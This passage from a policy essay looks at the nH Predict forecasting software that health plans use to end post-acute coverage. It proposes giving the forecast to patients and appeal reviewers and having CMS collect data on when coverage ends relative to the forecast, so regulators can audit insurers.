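None of these changes would make the model safe to use as a limit. Even a perfectly corrected forecast of 20 days would be ten days too short for patients who need 30.

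### Who should see the forecast

Patients and their lawyers often can't get the nH Predict report until they file a complaint. A plan could attach it to the notice that ends coverage. The contractor deciding the fast appeal could then compare the coverage end date with the forecast and check whether the plan's clinical reasons apply to this patient or only to an average one. The direct cost would be small, since the report already exists.

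Telling everyone the predicted date at admission is riskier. Families need early warning, but a facility that knows the date may arrange therapy around it or keep a patient until the expected coverage runs out. The forecast would then influence the stay even without a staff target. A wide range of dates would be enough for early planning, and the full report could follow if the health plan decided to stop paying.

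Regulators need different information, because a single forecast can't reveal a pattern. CMS could require plans to report, for each stay they manage, the original forecast, the dates of reviews, the day coverage ended and the result of any appeal. It could then publish the share of stays in which each insurer ended coverage within a day of the forecast, and send auditors to read charts at insurers where that share was unusually high. Insurers that use such software should already have most of these data, and reporting them would not expose source code or trade secrets. If plans also reported coordinators' performance goals, regulators could see directly whether a plan had turned its forecast into a target.
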